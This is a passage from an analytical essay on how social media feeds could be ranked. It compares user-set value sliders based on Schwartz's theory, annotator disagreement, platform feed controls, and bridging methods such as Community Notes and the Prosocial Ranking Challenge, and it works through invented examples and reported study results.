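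A recommender doesn't have one obvious role, though. A librarian, a newspaper editor and a shopkeeper all recommend things, but they follow different norms. People may expect a librarian to help them find what they ask for, and an editor to show them news they didn't know they needed. If users see the feed as a librarian and the company sees it as a shopkeeper, appealing to the feed's role only restates their disagreement. Norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that common training methods fix the standard when the company collects its data, while users and the world keep changing.

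Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values in a more structured form, which they call thick models of value. They argue that a ranking of preferences can't distinguish ambition from social pressure or affection from addiction, and that written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague to apply consistently. On a social network, for example, a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the ranking algorithm, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue. A thick model would restrict what counts as a value without deciding which values people should hold. It might exclude things that people want only as a means to something else, require that a norm come from a community's real practices, or require some account of why a new value improves on an old one.

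In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice. Some people first said that the Bible forbids abortion, but later mentioned the girl's chance to consult trusted mentors and her personal relationship with her faith. Participants then judged which values would make a person wiser in that situation, and the method used these judgments to look for the wisest values in the group. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

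That is an impressive level of agreement on such a divisive subject, but it may partly reflect what the interview filtered out. For some believers, "the Bible forbids it" is the actual reason, and a value about consulting mentors is a weaker substitute that non-religious people can also accept. The method treats slogans as distortions of people's values, which is often right, but somebody has to decide which statements are slogans. Edelman and colleagues say their approach doesn't impose a particular vision of a good life, but a believer who puts obedience to God before personal reflection might disagree. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

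## Ranking by each person's or community's own values

When people disagree about what belongs in a feed, a platform can rank the same posts differently for each person or community, according to values they choose, instead of deciding for everyone. To do this, it needs a list of values to choose from and a way to detect those values in posts.

### Nineteen values on a circle

Several recent studies take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that guide people in many situations and that matter more to some people than to others. The first version of his theory, from 1992, had ten values and drew on a questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and the current version has 19 values in four groups.

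| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives and blend into each other, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, so somebody who cares a lot about tradition will often care less about independent thought. These conflicts matter for a feed because it can put only one post first.

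### From sliders to a feed

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a ranking method on this theory. The language model GPT-4o reads a post and gives it a label from 0 to 6 for each value, where 0 means that the post doesn't support the value and 6 means that it expresses it strongly. The user moves a slider for each value to set a weight between −1 and 1. The score is then another weighted sum:

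score(user, post) = Σ w(v) × label(v, post)

The sum runs over the 19 values v, and tied posts stay in the order X gave them.

In the invented example of four posts, suppose the attack accuses B's politicians of banning books. A member of A gives independent thought a weight of 1 and tradition a weight of −0.5, and a member of B swaps those two weights. Both give societal security 0.5 and pleasure 0.25.

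| Post (invented) | Label | Score for a member of A | Score for a member of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attack on B's politicians | Independent thought, 4 | 4 (first) | −2 (fourth) |
| 2. A guide to flood-repair grants | Societal security, 5 | 2.5 (second) | 2.5 (second) |
| 3. A celebrity quarrel | Pleasure, 4 | 1 (third) | 1 (third) |
| 4. A defence of a tradition dear to B | Tradition, 6 | −3 (fourth) | 6 (first) |

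The order is 1, 2, 3, 4 for A and 4, 2, 3, 1 for B. Ranking each post by the share of the community that thinks it belongs in the feed would give the same two orders. The flood guide, which came last under any positive weights for likes and replies, comes second for both.

The sliders and the survey agree here only because the invented labels fit the survey. A label records which values a post expresses, not whether the post is true or fair. A careful essay against book bans and a smear about a ban that never happened could both get a 4 for independent thought. A post that mocks tradition gets a 0 for tradition, the same as a soup recipe. If a member of B raises the tradition slider, that does not move the mocking post below the recipe.

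### Testing the sliders

In the first experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then compared two unlabelled feeds of posts from their own X feed, and did this four times. One feed showed the 20 posts that scored highest on a value the person held strongly, and the other showed X's top 20. People correctly picked the feed with more of that value 76% of the time, and 37% of them were right all four times, compared with about 6% expected by guessing. They recognised the value of caring 90% of the time, but the value of not upsetting others only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

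In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. The researchers randomly limited how many sliders each person could move, from one to all 19. Those who moved one slider later recognised their own feed 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so about 62% of the time. Among people who moved more than one, the number of sliders made little difference.

Both experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they preferred to read it. Someone can recognise the feed with more humility and still find it dull. Recognition still matters, because a slider whose effect nobody notices gives people no real control.

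The researchers also compared X's ordering of posts with the ordering in 188 feeds made by the 47 people who could move every slider. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06. Ignoring ties, this means that about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

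Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want in their feeds. The figure alone can't show this, since a random order would also be uncorrelated with X's. It does show that the sliders changed the feeds a great deal, even though X had already selected every post.

Posts expressing self-transcendence values moved up far more than those expressing self-enhancement, so people given sliders mostly asked for more about the welfare of others. In X's own ranking, pleasure and stimulation were the most prominent values. The earlier study of X found that its algorithm favoured security and tradition, but it measured what the algorithm added to the posts available, not what the feed contained overall. The slider results come from Americans in a single session, and it is hard to say what they would choose after a tiring day at work.

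### Disagreement about the labels

The method also assumes that the labels are right, and people often disagree about them. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to label 5,211 posts from X for the 19 values, which produced 32,370 annotations. Everyone first completed some training and passed a short test. The researchers then measured how well each person's ranking of the values in a post matched other rankings of the same post.

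| A person's labels compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, off the shelf | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts that raters largely agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, calibrated to the person | 0.334 |

These numbers understate how much people agree. If two raters each see a single value in a post, but not the same one, the correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. Posts in which neither rater sees any value don't count. The differences between the rows are therefore more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

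To calibrate the model, Epstein and colleagues asked each person 25 extra questions about posts that had divided raters in a smaller study. Other models then used the answers to adjust the labels for that person. This helped, but about three-quarters of the total improvement over the off-the-shelf model came from training on posts that people agreed about. People evidently share an understanding of these values that the original model only partly captured, though there are also personal differences.

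Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result for GPT-4o, using posts from a dataset by Epstein and others. GPT-4o's labels were on average 0.95 points from the human average, while a single person's were 1.07 points away. Both results can be true because, if people's labels are widely scattered, a model that stays near the middle will be close to the average and still match few people. Such a model may be good enough for a feed that everybody shares, but less suited to a feed meant for one person.

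### What a majority label hides

Raters can disagree because one of them skimmed the post or misread a definition, an error she would probably correct if somebody pointed it out. They can also disagree because the post or the value is ambiguous. For example, all the raters of a post saying that not every disability is visible thought it expressed concern for all people, and none thought it expressed tradition, but they were divided about humility. Whether the post expresses humility depends on whether a reminder not to judge strangers too quickly counts as humility.

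People can also read a post carefully, understand the definitions and still see different values in it because their outlooks differ. One post described an American football player who had publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it was about thanking those who inspire us, and another thought it was about his success. For eight of the 19 values, how much a rater cared about the value helped predict whether she saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read.

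Training raters better reduces errors, and clearer definitions reduce ambiguity, but neither removes differences in outlook. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, the usual practice is to take the average or majority view. Suppose three raters give a post 6 for humility and three give it 0. The average is 3, the same as if all six had found it moderately humble, and a classifier trained on that label will learn a judgment that none of the raters made.

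When communities differ in size, a majority label also hides who disagreed. If the raters mirror the invented platform, 65% of them will say that the attack on B's politicians belongs in the feed. The label will then be "belongs", even though 80% of B disagreed.

Perspectivism is the view that this kind of variation between raters is information worth keeping. That seems right for judging humility, but it is much less attractive for judging accuracy. If raters are split over whether a claim about a vaccine is true, personalised labels would give each side the answer it already believes. So a platform that personalises its labels still has to decide which questions have the same answer for everyone.

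### Bigger menus and plain requests

Nineteen sliders leave out much of what people want from a feed, such as jokes. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines six existing lists of values into a library of 78, including humour, wisdom and accuracy. Users choose which values to raise or lower, and a browser extension reorders their X feed about 70 posts at a time. Ten of the 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a single list.

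The researchers then gave 257 people either the full library or one of the six lists. On average, people with the library raised cheerfulness and usefulness the most, and lowered spam and restraint. But whoever writes the list has some influence over what people appear to value. People with a shorter list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 for people with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues think people with the library may have found more precise substitutes, such as tolerance or compassion. That is plausible, although some of them may not have reached equality, because they had ten minutes to consider 78 values.

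The library also excludes anything that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, so nobody can use these controls to ask for a varied feed.

Plain language avoids the need for a menu. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type requests, such as one for respectful posts from a different perspective. A language model judges how well items fit a large number of sample requests, and a much cheaper model learns to imitate it. The system adds the result to the ranking score:

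score(user, item, request) = usual score + w × fit(user, item, request)

The faster model is quick enough for the request to influence which items the system fetches. The sliders can only rearrange posts that X has already fetched, so they can't help a person who wants caring posts if there are none among them.

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on films with 19 users of the review site Letterboxd. People rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 out of 7 when they could type requests as well as filter by genre and decade, compared with 3.2 when they could only use the filters. Typed requests also raised satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7, while the number of films people marked as interesting stayed about the same. Letterboxd users are mostly film enthusiasts, though, and may enjoy describing what they want to watch more than most people would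 enjoy describing their ideal news feed.

### Feeds that other people build

People who don't want to design a feed can use someone else's. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that anybody can subscribe to. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are publicly available, some with tens of thousands of users. A birdwatching club could run a feed by its own standards without persuading anyone else to accept them.

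Building a feed takes more effort than using one someone else has made. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a tool that turns a plain description of an ideal feed into a list of sources and a ranking, which 15 Bluesky users tried for a median of 11 days. One of the researchers says in *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) that the users felt liberated from the algorithm but found it tiring to be intentional about everything. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared simpler and richer sets of controls for a Bluesky feed, and the richer ones didn't necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could check what a control had done and fix it if it had gone wrong.

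### Controls on the large platforms in 2026

The largest platforms have started to give people more control over their feeds, mostly over topics. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of topics that the app predicts they like and lets them change it. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, it began as a test on short videos in October 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. NDTV's *Your Social Media Feed Is About To Change Forever. Here's How* reports that people on Threads can privately ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, and that TikTok has sliders and keyword filters that also catch related words.

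Topic controls let a user ask for less politics, but not for political posts with less contempt in them. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that people also can't use Instagram's feature to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has acknowledged that following people used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed, but quietly stopped working as recommendations took over.

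In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to make guesses about a user. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* says most of them now have one, but have made it hard to reach or let the setting lapse. Dutch judges ordered Meta to remember the user's choice after they close and reopen the app, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, accuses YouTube of making its version hard to find.

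A feed without profiling lets people reject the platform's guesses about them, but gives them no way to say what they value. *Reclaiming the Algorithm* therefore argues that users should also be able to choose a recommender run by someone other than the platform, as they already can on Bluesky.

### How many people use controls

Carroll and colleagues write that people rarely use the existing controls and that these often don't work, but they give no figures. A Social Media Today writer predicts that people won't use Instagram's new feature and suspects that Meta is counting on this, because its recommendations keep people on its apps. This is an opinion, but it fits Meta's incentives.

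In the 2023 experiment on X, 76% of the active American users recruited were on the default algorithmic feed, and nearly a quarter were using the chronological one. This is only indirect evidence of whether people would adjust their own feeds, because choosing between two ready-made feeds takes much less effort than setting 19 sliders, and people in the slider research were paid to do it.

Low use of a setting doesn't show that people are happy with the default. If a setting disappears whenever the app restarts, people will learn not to bother with it. One person told Kolluri and colleagues that marking posts as "not interested" didn't last, because a single mistake brought the same topics back.

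### Objections to letting people choose

In the invented example, A's feed begins with an attack on B's politicians and ends with the defence of B's tradition. With a thousand posts instead of four, most members of A would never scroll far enough to see the defence. Each community would get what it asked for, but A would know B mainly through attacks on it. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues gives some support for this, since feeds built from people's stated preferences contained fewer posts by their political opponents but about as many attacks on those opponents.

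Defenders can reply that choosing values is different from choosing opinions. People with the full library gave "broadminded" a positive weight on average, and people can type a request for opposing views. In the example, ranking by engagement also puts the attack first for both communities, so it is hardly a better way for A to get to know B. These are fair points, but they depend on people wanting to hear from the other side. None of the studies lasted long enough to show whether people who chose their own values became more isolated.

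A platform could instead limit users' control over the values that shape their feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest preventing users from giving a value much less weight than the rest of the population does, or mixing in posts that appeal to people with different values, an approach called bridging. Both would override some users' choices.

Choosing as a community creates a similar problem inside the community. In A, 5% don't want the attack in the feed and 15% want the defence of B's tradition, but a single ranking for everyone in A overrides both preferences, much as a majority label does. Individual settings avoid this, and so does letting people switch to another community feed, if another one suits them.

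A more serious objection, in my example as in real feeds, concerns people who never see the feed at all.

If the attack on B's politicians is unfair, its success among A's members harms those politicians, whom the members' sliders don't take into account. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, argues that ranking already centres on the individual user's enjoyment and sense of agency, and that too much focus on these can silence people or threaten democracy. Personal sliders could leave that focus in place.

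People used the sliders to ask for more posts about the welfare of others, which is somewhat reassuring, but a post can express great concern for one group while spreading rumours about another. A platform could also add terms to the score that no user can switch off. Bernstein and colleagues describe how to build such a term by turning an established survey scale into instructions for a language model. In their example, the model rates how far a post supports political violence or other antidemocratic attitudes. In experiments with American partisans, feeds that took these ratings into account reduced hostility between the parties compared with feeds ranked by engagement. But Bernstein and colleagues note that demoting likely disinformation may also demote sources that part of the population trusts and wants to read.

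Some users never choose anything. A platform could infer their values from their clicks, but this brings back all the problems of reading values from behaviour. The platform would also be keeping a profile of each person's values without asking, and Epstein and colleagues warn that measuring values could help advertisers target people with messages that appeal to them.

A questionnaire at sign-up would be more open, but people's values are only a rough guide to the feed they want. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the average correlation between their questionnaire answers and their slider settings was 0.39. A person may care deeply about security and still not want to read about burglaries every evening. According to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026), Mosseri has shown prototypes that put Instagram's topic controls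 inside the feed, which should at least make them harder to overlook. Anyone who still ignores them will get the default weights, which somebody at the company has to choose.

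## Ranking by agreement between opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of, rather than giving each community its own order. On the invented platform, it would raise the flood guide, which 62% of A and 60% of B think belongs in the feed, and lower the attack on B's politicians. Unlike the value sliders, it takes account of the people a post attacks as well as those who enjoy it.

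### Where the idea came from

The technology researcher Aviv Ovadya set out the idea under the name "bridging-based ranking" in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022) and expanded it that May into a report, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). The report focuses mainly on what a ranking encourages people to produce. Letting people choose their own rankings helps readers but does little to change the incentives of politicians and journalists. If a politician's supporters choose feeds full of insults to their opponents, the politician still benefits from insulting them.

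*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which people can have while still disagreeing. No platform can measure that for each post, so designers need a proxy. The most common is "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with each other. Ranking by diverse approval is different from showing people more posts by their opponents, which some research suggests can make relations worse.

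Designers used diverse approval before it had this name. In 2012 the Australian policy forum YourView began giving its users credibility scores. A user's score rose when people who disagreed with her about an issue supported her comments on it, and rose more if those people had high scores themselves. Polis, which Taiwan has used for public consultations, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote and shows how much support each comment has in each group.

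Facebook tried something similar for ranking comments, according to documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. According to Thorburn and Ovadya's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Nieman Lab, 2023), the comments that people from diverse audiences reacted well to were better on the whole, and users reported them far less often for hate, bullying or incitement to violence. The second finding is less impressive than it sounds, since people mostly report comments they dislike, and few people disliked these.

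### How Community Notes works

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, a feature of X that began as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts that might be misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give the core of the model:

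predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater position × note position)

The general mean is how favourably people rate notes overall. The rater term is higher for people who are generous to every note, and the note term is higher for notes that people find helpful whichever side they are on. The last part of the formula multiplies the rater's position by the note's position on a line that has one side of the main disagreement at the positive end and the other at the negative end. The product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

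The system adjusts all the terms until its predictions are as close as possible to people's ratings, with a penalty on large values. This puts people who rate notes alike near each other, even though nobody has labelled which side they are on.

Suppose volunteers rated the four invented posts as if they were notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and that the ratings matched the survey. Suppose also that the model has placed everyone in A at +1 and everyone in B at −1, and that the general mean is 0.5. Leaving out the rater terms and the penalty, these values fit the ratings exactly:

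| Post (invented) | Its own term | Its position | Predicted rating in A | Predicted rating in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attack on B's politicians | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2. A guide to flood-repair grants | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3. A celebrity quarrel | −0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4. A defence of a tradition dear to B | 0.025 | −0.375 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For the attack, 0.5 + 0.075 + 0.375 gives the 95% approval in A, and 0.5 + 0.075 − 0.375 gives the 20% approval in B. Most of its approval in A above the 0.5 baseline therefore comes from its position, and its own term is lower than the flood guide's. The relative size of the two groups doesn't affect that term, so the larger group can't get a note shown just by outnumbering the other. If A supplied 90% of the raters instead of 60%, the attack's average rating would rise from 0.65 to 0.875, but its own term would still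 be 0.075.

X shows a note when the note's own term is above a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff matters a lot. In this simplified version, a post's own term is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.05, the attack would pass, even though 80% of B rejected it. With a cutoff of 0.3, the two rates would have to average 80%, so a note that everybody in A found helpful would still need approval from 60% of B. The flood guide would fail too. A strict cutoff keeps out one-sided notes, but it also keeps out many useful ones.

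The evidence on how well this works is encouraging, but it dates from when the feature was a small, early experiment. Ovadya's 2022 report cites Twitter's own surveys, in which most American users, including people from across the political spectrum, found the notes that passed at least somewhat helpful. It also cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, in which a note's overall rating rose with the share of its ratings that came from the same political side, which is the bias the position terms are meant to remove. The study also found that the combined ratings of enough users matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely.

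Agreement between opposed groups can be a sign of accuracy because the groups tend to make different mistakes. A false story that flatters group A might fool 60% of A but only 10% of group B, so few such stories would convince both. But a false story about foreigners might fool 60% of each group, and the formula would treat it as a success. A true correction that embarrasses one group may also never pass, however good its evidence.

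### The formula is a choice

A platform that has measured approval in two groups can rank posts by the lower of the two figures, by their product, or by their average. Ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the posts' own terms in the simplified Community Notes model.

| Post (invented) | Lower of the two | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attack on B's politicians | 0.20 (third) | 0.19 (second) | 0.575 (second) |
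| 2. A guide to flood-repair grants | 0.60 (first) | 0.37 (first) | 0.61 (first) |
| 3. A celebrity quarrel | 0.30 (second) | 0.09 (fourth) | 0.30 (fourth) |
| 4. A defence of a tradition dear to B | 0.15 (fourth) | 0.135 (third) | 0.525 (third) |

The flood guide ranks first under every formula, but the order of the other posts varies. If the platform ranks posts by the lower of their two approval figures, enthusiasm in one group can't make up for dislike in the other. The celebrity quarrel then comes second, even though 70% of each community don't want it in the feed. If the platform multiplies the two figures instead, doubling a post's approval in one group makes up for halving it in the other. This puts the attack second, even though B overwhelmingly rejects it.

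The average penalises one-sided approval even less. A post with 50% approval in both communities would rank above the attack by product (0.25 to 0.19) but below it by average (0.50 to 0.575). All three formulas could reasonably be called bridging, and the survey data can't show which is right. That depends on how much one side's dislike should count against the other's enthusiasm.

From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues used two of these methods together in a much harder setting, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The participants answered questions and voted on each other's answers. The researchers selected answers with high support in the least supportive group. They added answers that did well in the Community Notes model, marking them down if their positions were far from zero. A language model turned these into clearer statements, human experts reviewed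 them, and the participants voted again. The final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders, had at least 84% support on each side.

That is a remarkable result in the middle of a war, but everyone involved was already working for peace. The project also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of such ideas in people's real feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the browser-extension experiment mentioned earlier. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. The control group's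 posts passed through the same server unchanged, so every group had the same delay.

The main outcome was affective polarization, or dislike of people who support the opposing political side. The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. They combined the differences between the answers for the two parties into an index. In the table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

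| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
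| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Across all five rankings combined, polarization fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. On its own, this drop falls just short of statistical significance, and the true change could be anything from a three-degree drop to roughly none. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own.

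Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or news knowledge, even for the ranking that added news.

All five alternative rankings have estimates in the direction of less polarization. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, takes this as a sign that the platforms' own rankings tend to polarize people and that most alternatives would be an improvement. It is some evidence for that, but the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If that group became a little more polarized by chance, all five alternatives would look better.

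The Diverse Approval ranking is the closest of the five to bridging as Ovadya and Thorburn describe it, and it had the smallest estimated effect. This was a weak test of bridging because the ranking used a language model's predictions instead of real people's approval. The model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging each post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. A post counted as bridging if both scores were at least 3, and posts were more likely to appear when the lower of their two scores was higher. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against real people's opinions. The estimate of the ranking's effect is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the two successful rankings.

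People's reported experiences got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people didn't follow to their feeds. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization and the largest estimated decline in people's experience. A platform that ranked by user satisfaction alone might well have rejected it.

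The overall changes in active time, down on Facebook and Reddit and up on X, need more caution than the paper's abstract suggests. They almost match the results for the first two rankings in the table alone, so they probably reflect mainly those two. On X, the simple average of the five separate estimates is an increase of only 0.13 minutes a day, compared with the overall figure of 0.32, and Diverse Approval reduced active time by half a minute. Stafford also points out that use fell on two of the three platforms, despite the paper's emphasis on not sacrificing engagement. Still, these changes are all small, and a platform could probably accept them.

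### Other experiments, and whether the effects matter

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect in much less time. According to Stray and colleagues, the researchers used a browser extension to move polarizing posts down people's feeds on X. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had shrunk by 2.1 degrees. An earlier experiment, in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side, reduced it by 0.96 degrees.

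The Facebook and Instagram experiments that found no political effects tested other changes, such as chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer posts from like-minded sources, none of which specifically targets hostility. Both Piccardi's experiment and one of the two successful rankings in the Challenge moved hostile posts down, which suggests that demoting hostile posts may matter more than promoting kind ones. But the Challenge was too small to show that adding the demotion made a difference, since results with and without it were statistically indistinguishable.

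The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* notes that reducing the 40-degree gap by 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of growth, since the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. One-off treatments such as a conversation or a quiz achieve 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects fade, whereas a platform can leave a new ranking in place. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts one of the rankings, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing. People who become less polarized may also share less polarizing material with others, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to produce insults if insults stopped bringing attention.

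The point about phones is persuasive, but even double the effect would narrow the gap only from about 40 degrees to 37. The effect on politicians and journalists could be much larger, as European parties' reaction to Facebook's 2018 change suggests, but experiments on individual users can't measure it. Bridging could also go wrong, because once it brings attention, people will try to fake it. Ovadya and Thorburn list what "bridging-bait" would look like among their open questions.

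### Cat videos and unpopular causes

If a platform ranks everything by diverse approval, a method called bridging, posts that hardly anybody objects to, such as cat videos, may push politics out of the feed. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found evidence of this in data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook (*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*). A simple version of bridging can raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it can also push down links about controversial topics.

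They suggest taking account of topics. A platform could, for instance, reserve some places for immigration and fill them with the immigration articles that win the most agreement. Those articles would compete with each other rather than with articles about cats. The Diverse Approval ranking did something similar. It replaced political and social posts only with other political and social posts, and added more of these if they made up less than 15% of the feed. Somebody still has to decide how many places each topic deserves.

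Reserving places for politics doesn't help a cause that is unpopular on both sides. In the nineteenth century, a call for votes for women would probably have scored badly with men of every party. Ranking by engagement might have served the suffragists better, because angry replies would have raised their ranking. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that even destructive conflict may drive social change, so a ranking that calms people down could also protect an unjust status quo.

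One answer is that readers can approve of an argument without accepting its conclusion, because they may think it is fair and worth hearing. A platform could therefore ask whether a post is valuable instead of whether it is right. This would help some dissenters, but it would also require them to win the respect of people who may despise them, which those who defend the majority view don't have to do. Community Notes makes bridging a condition for being seen. Using it as one term in the ranking score is probably safer, because an unpopular post could still rise for other reasons.

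### Which divide, and whose idea of toxic

The two sides can also agree on something harmful. Suppose a third group, C, makes up 5% of each invented community, and 70% of A and 70% of B approve of a post that mocks C. The post would rank above the flood guide under all three formulas. If the platform counted C separately and only 2% of its members approved, the post's lowest score would be 0.02, and it would almost certainly come last. The ranking therefore depends on which groups the designer chooses to compare.

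The Community Notes model finds the main divide in the ratings instead of relying on a designer to choose it, but it could easily miss C, whose members are few and spread across both sides. A version with more than one dimension might detect them. Designers could also measure agreement in many groups, defined by age, religion, gender and so on, and rank each statement by its lowest score. Konya and colleagues warn that this can exclude a statement that bridges the most important divide because one small group seems to dislike it, which may only be a prediction error. Chance also lowers the score. If 80% of people in each of twelve groups agree with a statement and the platform asks ten people per group, the lowest result will average about 58%. Some divides also don't need bridging, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing, an example from Ovadya and Thorburn, because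 the two groups can happily ignore each other.

The Challenge's first two rankings judged the text of each post, which avoided the question of groups but made the rankings depend on contested labels. For example, their classifiers counted moral outrage against a post, although outrage is sometimes justified. The researchers dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. These corrections were sensible, but they also show that a label can be far from what it is supposed to measure.

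Even an accurate label may not identify what harms people. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension's classifier defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is somewhat likely to make people leave a discussion. It predicts what share of human raters would call a text toxic. The extension hid anything above 0.33, so it could hide a post that about two-thirds of raters would not call toxic.

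After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among people whose feeds were filtered. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of random non-toxic content had no such effect. The filtered group also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Of the toxic political posts that the extension removed and the researchers could assign to a side, most came from the user's own side. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people lost track of what those around them were arguing about.

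This doesn't show that toxic posts are good for society, since a post that makes its readers feel less alone may still hurt its target. It also doesn't show that every way of reducing toxicity is harmful. The Challenge ranking that moved toxic posts down without removing them had no detectable effect on well-being. The two experiments measured mental health differently, but moving posts down seems less risky than hiding them.

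Improving one measure of division can make another worse. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an experiment in which one treatment reduced people's hostility to the other party but increased their support for political violence. Whether that treatment counts as bridging depends on which of the two matters more. Ovadya argues that no ranking is neutral, because a chronological or engagement-based feed also affects which people and ideas succeed. If so, the lack of a neutral definition of bridging is no reason to keep the existing ranking, but a platform that switches to bridging still has to choose a definition.

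## Who decides what a feed is for when people disagree

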